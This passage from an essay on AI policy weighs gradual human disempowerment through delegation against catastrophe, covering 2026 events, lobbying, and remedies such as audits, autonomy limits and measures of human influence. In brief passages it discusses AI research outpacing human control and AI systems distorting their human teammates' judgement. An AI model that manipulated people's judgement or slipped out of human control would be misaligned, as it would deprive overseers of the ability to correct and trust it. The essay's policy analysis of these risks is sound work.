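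Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a permanent loss caused by a catastrophe from one that happens without a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and, if one happens, a 20% chance that people never recover. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 5% × 20% = 1%. Any chance of losing control gradually would add to that 1%. A government that planned only for catastrophes would be treating that added chance as zero.

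### The political response in 2026

Most of the AI policy that governments and companies debated in 2026 was about catastrophes. The quickest action came in June. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found similar capabilities in it.

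This is good evidence that a government can still take a powerful AI system away from its maker, but weaker evidence that societies can reverse delegation. Other models remained available, so Anthropic's customers could switch to another AI instead of giving the work back to people. Officials were also responding to what the models could do, not to how many decisions organisations had handed to the models.

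In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They feared that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company could risk slowing down alone.

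The employees thus blame the same competitive pressure as people who hold the erosion view. Automating AI research is also a form of delegation, but nothing the employees ask for in their letter would directly affect benefits offices or insurers. Slower progress might help them indirectly. One signatory, Edward Hughes, argued that it would give people time to understand changes across society. But organisations could keep delegating work to the models they already had.

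On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. It called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

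Of these proposals, the waiting period comes closest to a legal limit on delegation, though it covers only one kind of work in one industry. VandeHei and Allen also reported that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay is a small counterexample to the idea that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they should restrain. He argued that large AI companies could absorb the costs while makers of small, specialised models could not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Both objections are reasons to let someone other than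 Anthropic write the details, but they don't show that the rules would be bad, since a rule can protect the public and also benefit a market leader.

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen quote its warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". OpenAI thus accepts the erosion view's long-standing claim that alignment alone would not keep people in control. But a limit on superintelligence would not stop a ministry from replacing its officials with cheaper AI agents that are no more capable than they are.

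Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke that day. His main worry was that AI might advance faster than people could control it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The principle that humans must retain control is broad enough to cover the benefits agent, but it doesn't specify whether people must approve decisions, set the rules, or be able to take the work back. A government could claim to comply because a minister had an off switch, even if shutting the system down would be too disruptive to do in practice.

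Legislators have moved much more slowly than the Commerce Department. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen noted, the United States had a voluntary accord between the companies and no new laws. That could change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. In the midterm elections, voters showed that they were "unhappy about AI", as one observer put it in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In the model's terms, c for dangerous AI looks fairly large when a government can act by decree and small when it needs a law. The events of 2026 provide much less evidence about c for gradual delegation, because hardly anyone in power tried to correct it.

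### What AI companies' money buys

Lobbying is the most direct way to turn economic power into political power. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That sum is less than 1% of what all sides spent on the 2024 federal elections.

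The industry is also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Political spending has not made AI executives popular in Washington either, where they were becoming a "monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

It is hard to tell how often lobbying decides the outcome. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after several large AI companies opposed it. But some of the bill's opponents were scholars who believed the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A year later, California passed a narrower law requiring large AI developers to publish safety information. The companies may have helped delay and weaken regulation, but they didn't prevent it.

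So k is above zero, but for now it doesn't look large enough to overwhelm correction. This could change if AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes. Ordinary delegation may also attract less resistance than rules for AI developers do. When a ministry considers buying an AI agent to handle benefits claims, the supplier will send a sales team, but the people whose claims the agent will later refuse are unlikely to object because they don't yet know they will be affected.

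### The case against extraordinary intervention

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against giving governments extraordinary powers over AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

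- restricts people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has happened
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making laws

They wrote before the June order, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models seems to fit all three criteria.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that government powers to restrict AI would grow, because restrictions on a few companies would work for only a few months before others matched the technology. Governments would then need to control openly available models as well, and perhaps research. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning, but also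 shows that a democracy can take back powers it has given the state.

Their alternative is resilience. To guard against cyberattacks, for example, governments would help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their own weaknesses instead of trying to keep capable AI out of attackers' hands. The essay is about misuse, so it does not directly address the erosion view. But Kulveit and colleagues, on the erosion side, also warn against repairs that give the state more power over its citizens.

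Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a weakness in their own plan. Resilience needs many agencies and legislators to work together, and they say that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have hobbled the American government. They call its record on resilience "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. This is a problem for the absorption view, which needs governments to be good at ordinary policymaking. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments can improve, but their view of c rests on hope rather than measurement.

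### Remedies for gradual delegation

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they believe people can still intervene. They suggest several directions for research and policy, some of which overlap with Narayanan and Kapoor's.

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Keeps the press, courts and public agencies able to correct problems | Governments must pay before the harm is obvious |
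| Transparency and audits | Help people find faults sooner | A reliable system passes, however many people it replaces |
| Limits on AI autonomy | Keep people in important roles | Firms and countries gain by evading them |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Pay for human work and support people's incomes | The state comes to depend on AI companies |
| AI delegates for citizens | Let people contest decisions at a machine's speed | People must trust whoever makes the delegate |
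| Measures of human influence | Show a decline before it is complete | Researchers don't yet agree on what to count |

Limits on AI autonomy address the problem most directly. A law could require a person to make certain decisions, or stop AI systems from owning assets. But the more valuable the activity a limit prevents, the more people gain by evading it. A country that kept strict limits might also fall behind its neighbours, and the most powerful economies could be those where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. A stopgap could still be valuable if it kept trained people in place for twenty years while researchers looked for something better.

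Taxes on AI have a similar problem. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax that, if it succeeded, would bring in a growing share of the budget, which is how a rentier state begins. A government could reduce this risk by paying the revenue into a fund with strict spending rules, so that it still had to raise most of its budget from citizens. That would work only while enough citizens had incomes to tax.

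An AI delegate would act for one person as the benefits agent acts for the office. The woman whose claim the office refused because of two deposits could have her delegate find the messages in which her sister offered the loan, then write and send the appeal within minutes. Delegates for thousands of claimants could compare refusals and find a pattern that no single delegate would have found alone. This could greatly increase c. But the office might respond to so many appeals by having another agent judge them, and then no people would be involved on either side. The claimant would still be better off than with no appeal, as long as the company that supplied her delegate didn't also supply the office.

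The two sides would probably disagree most about open competition. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make AI widely available, including through openly released models, so that no single company or government can control it. That could keep five computing companies from dominating a state's budget. But it would also make AI cheaper, which could speed up the replacement of people that worries those who expect delegation to erode human control.

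### Measuring people's influence

Economic statistics can't yet show how much of a country's output comes from AI, because they divide income between labour and capital. Kulveit and colleagues want to count AI's share separately. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex new laws are. These measures would be informative but easy to misread. Tax law, for instance, was complex long before AI, and an executive who signs whatever an AI recommends would still count as the decision-maker.

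Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI decisions, on the theory that challenges become rarer as people lose the ability to make them. But people also challenge decisions less when the decisions improve. A benefits office could separate the two explanations by auditing a random sample of refusals. If wrongful refusals held steady while appeals fell by half, claimants would probably be losing the ability or the will to object.

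Individual conversations with AI may offer another sign of lost control. Sharma and colleagues, who studied Claude users, describe how competition could lead to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but the AI distorts its teammates' judgement, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody really holds. Repeating the study every year would show whether such distortion was becoming more common, though data from one company's chatbot can't represent a whole economy.

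Supporters of both views could accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their proposals include early warning systems, monitoring of how people use AI, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Kulveit and colleagues also want better monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor call their proposals "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI turns out, and none requires extraordinary powers.

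Incident reports would miss much of what people who expect erosion fear, however, because an agent that works well produces no incidents. Governments could cheaply fill part of this gap by also requiring each public office to publish every year how many decisions AI makes alone, how many employees could still do the work, and how long the office took to resume it in its last drill. If a benefits office reported forty trained assessors one year and three the next, parliament would learn of the drop while the other thirty-seven still remembered how to assess a claim.
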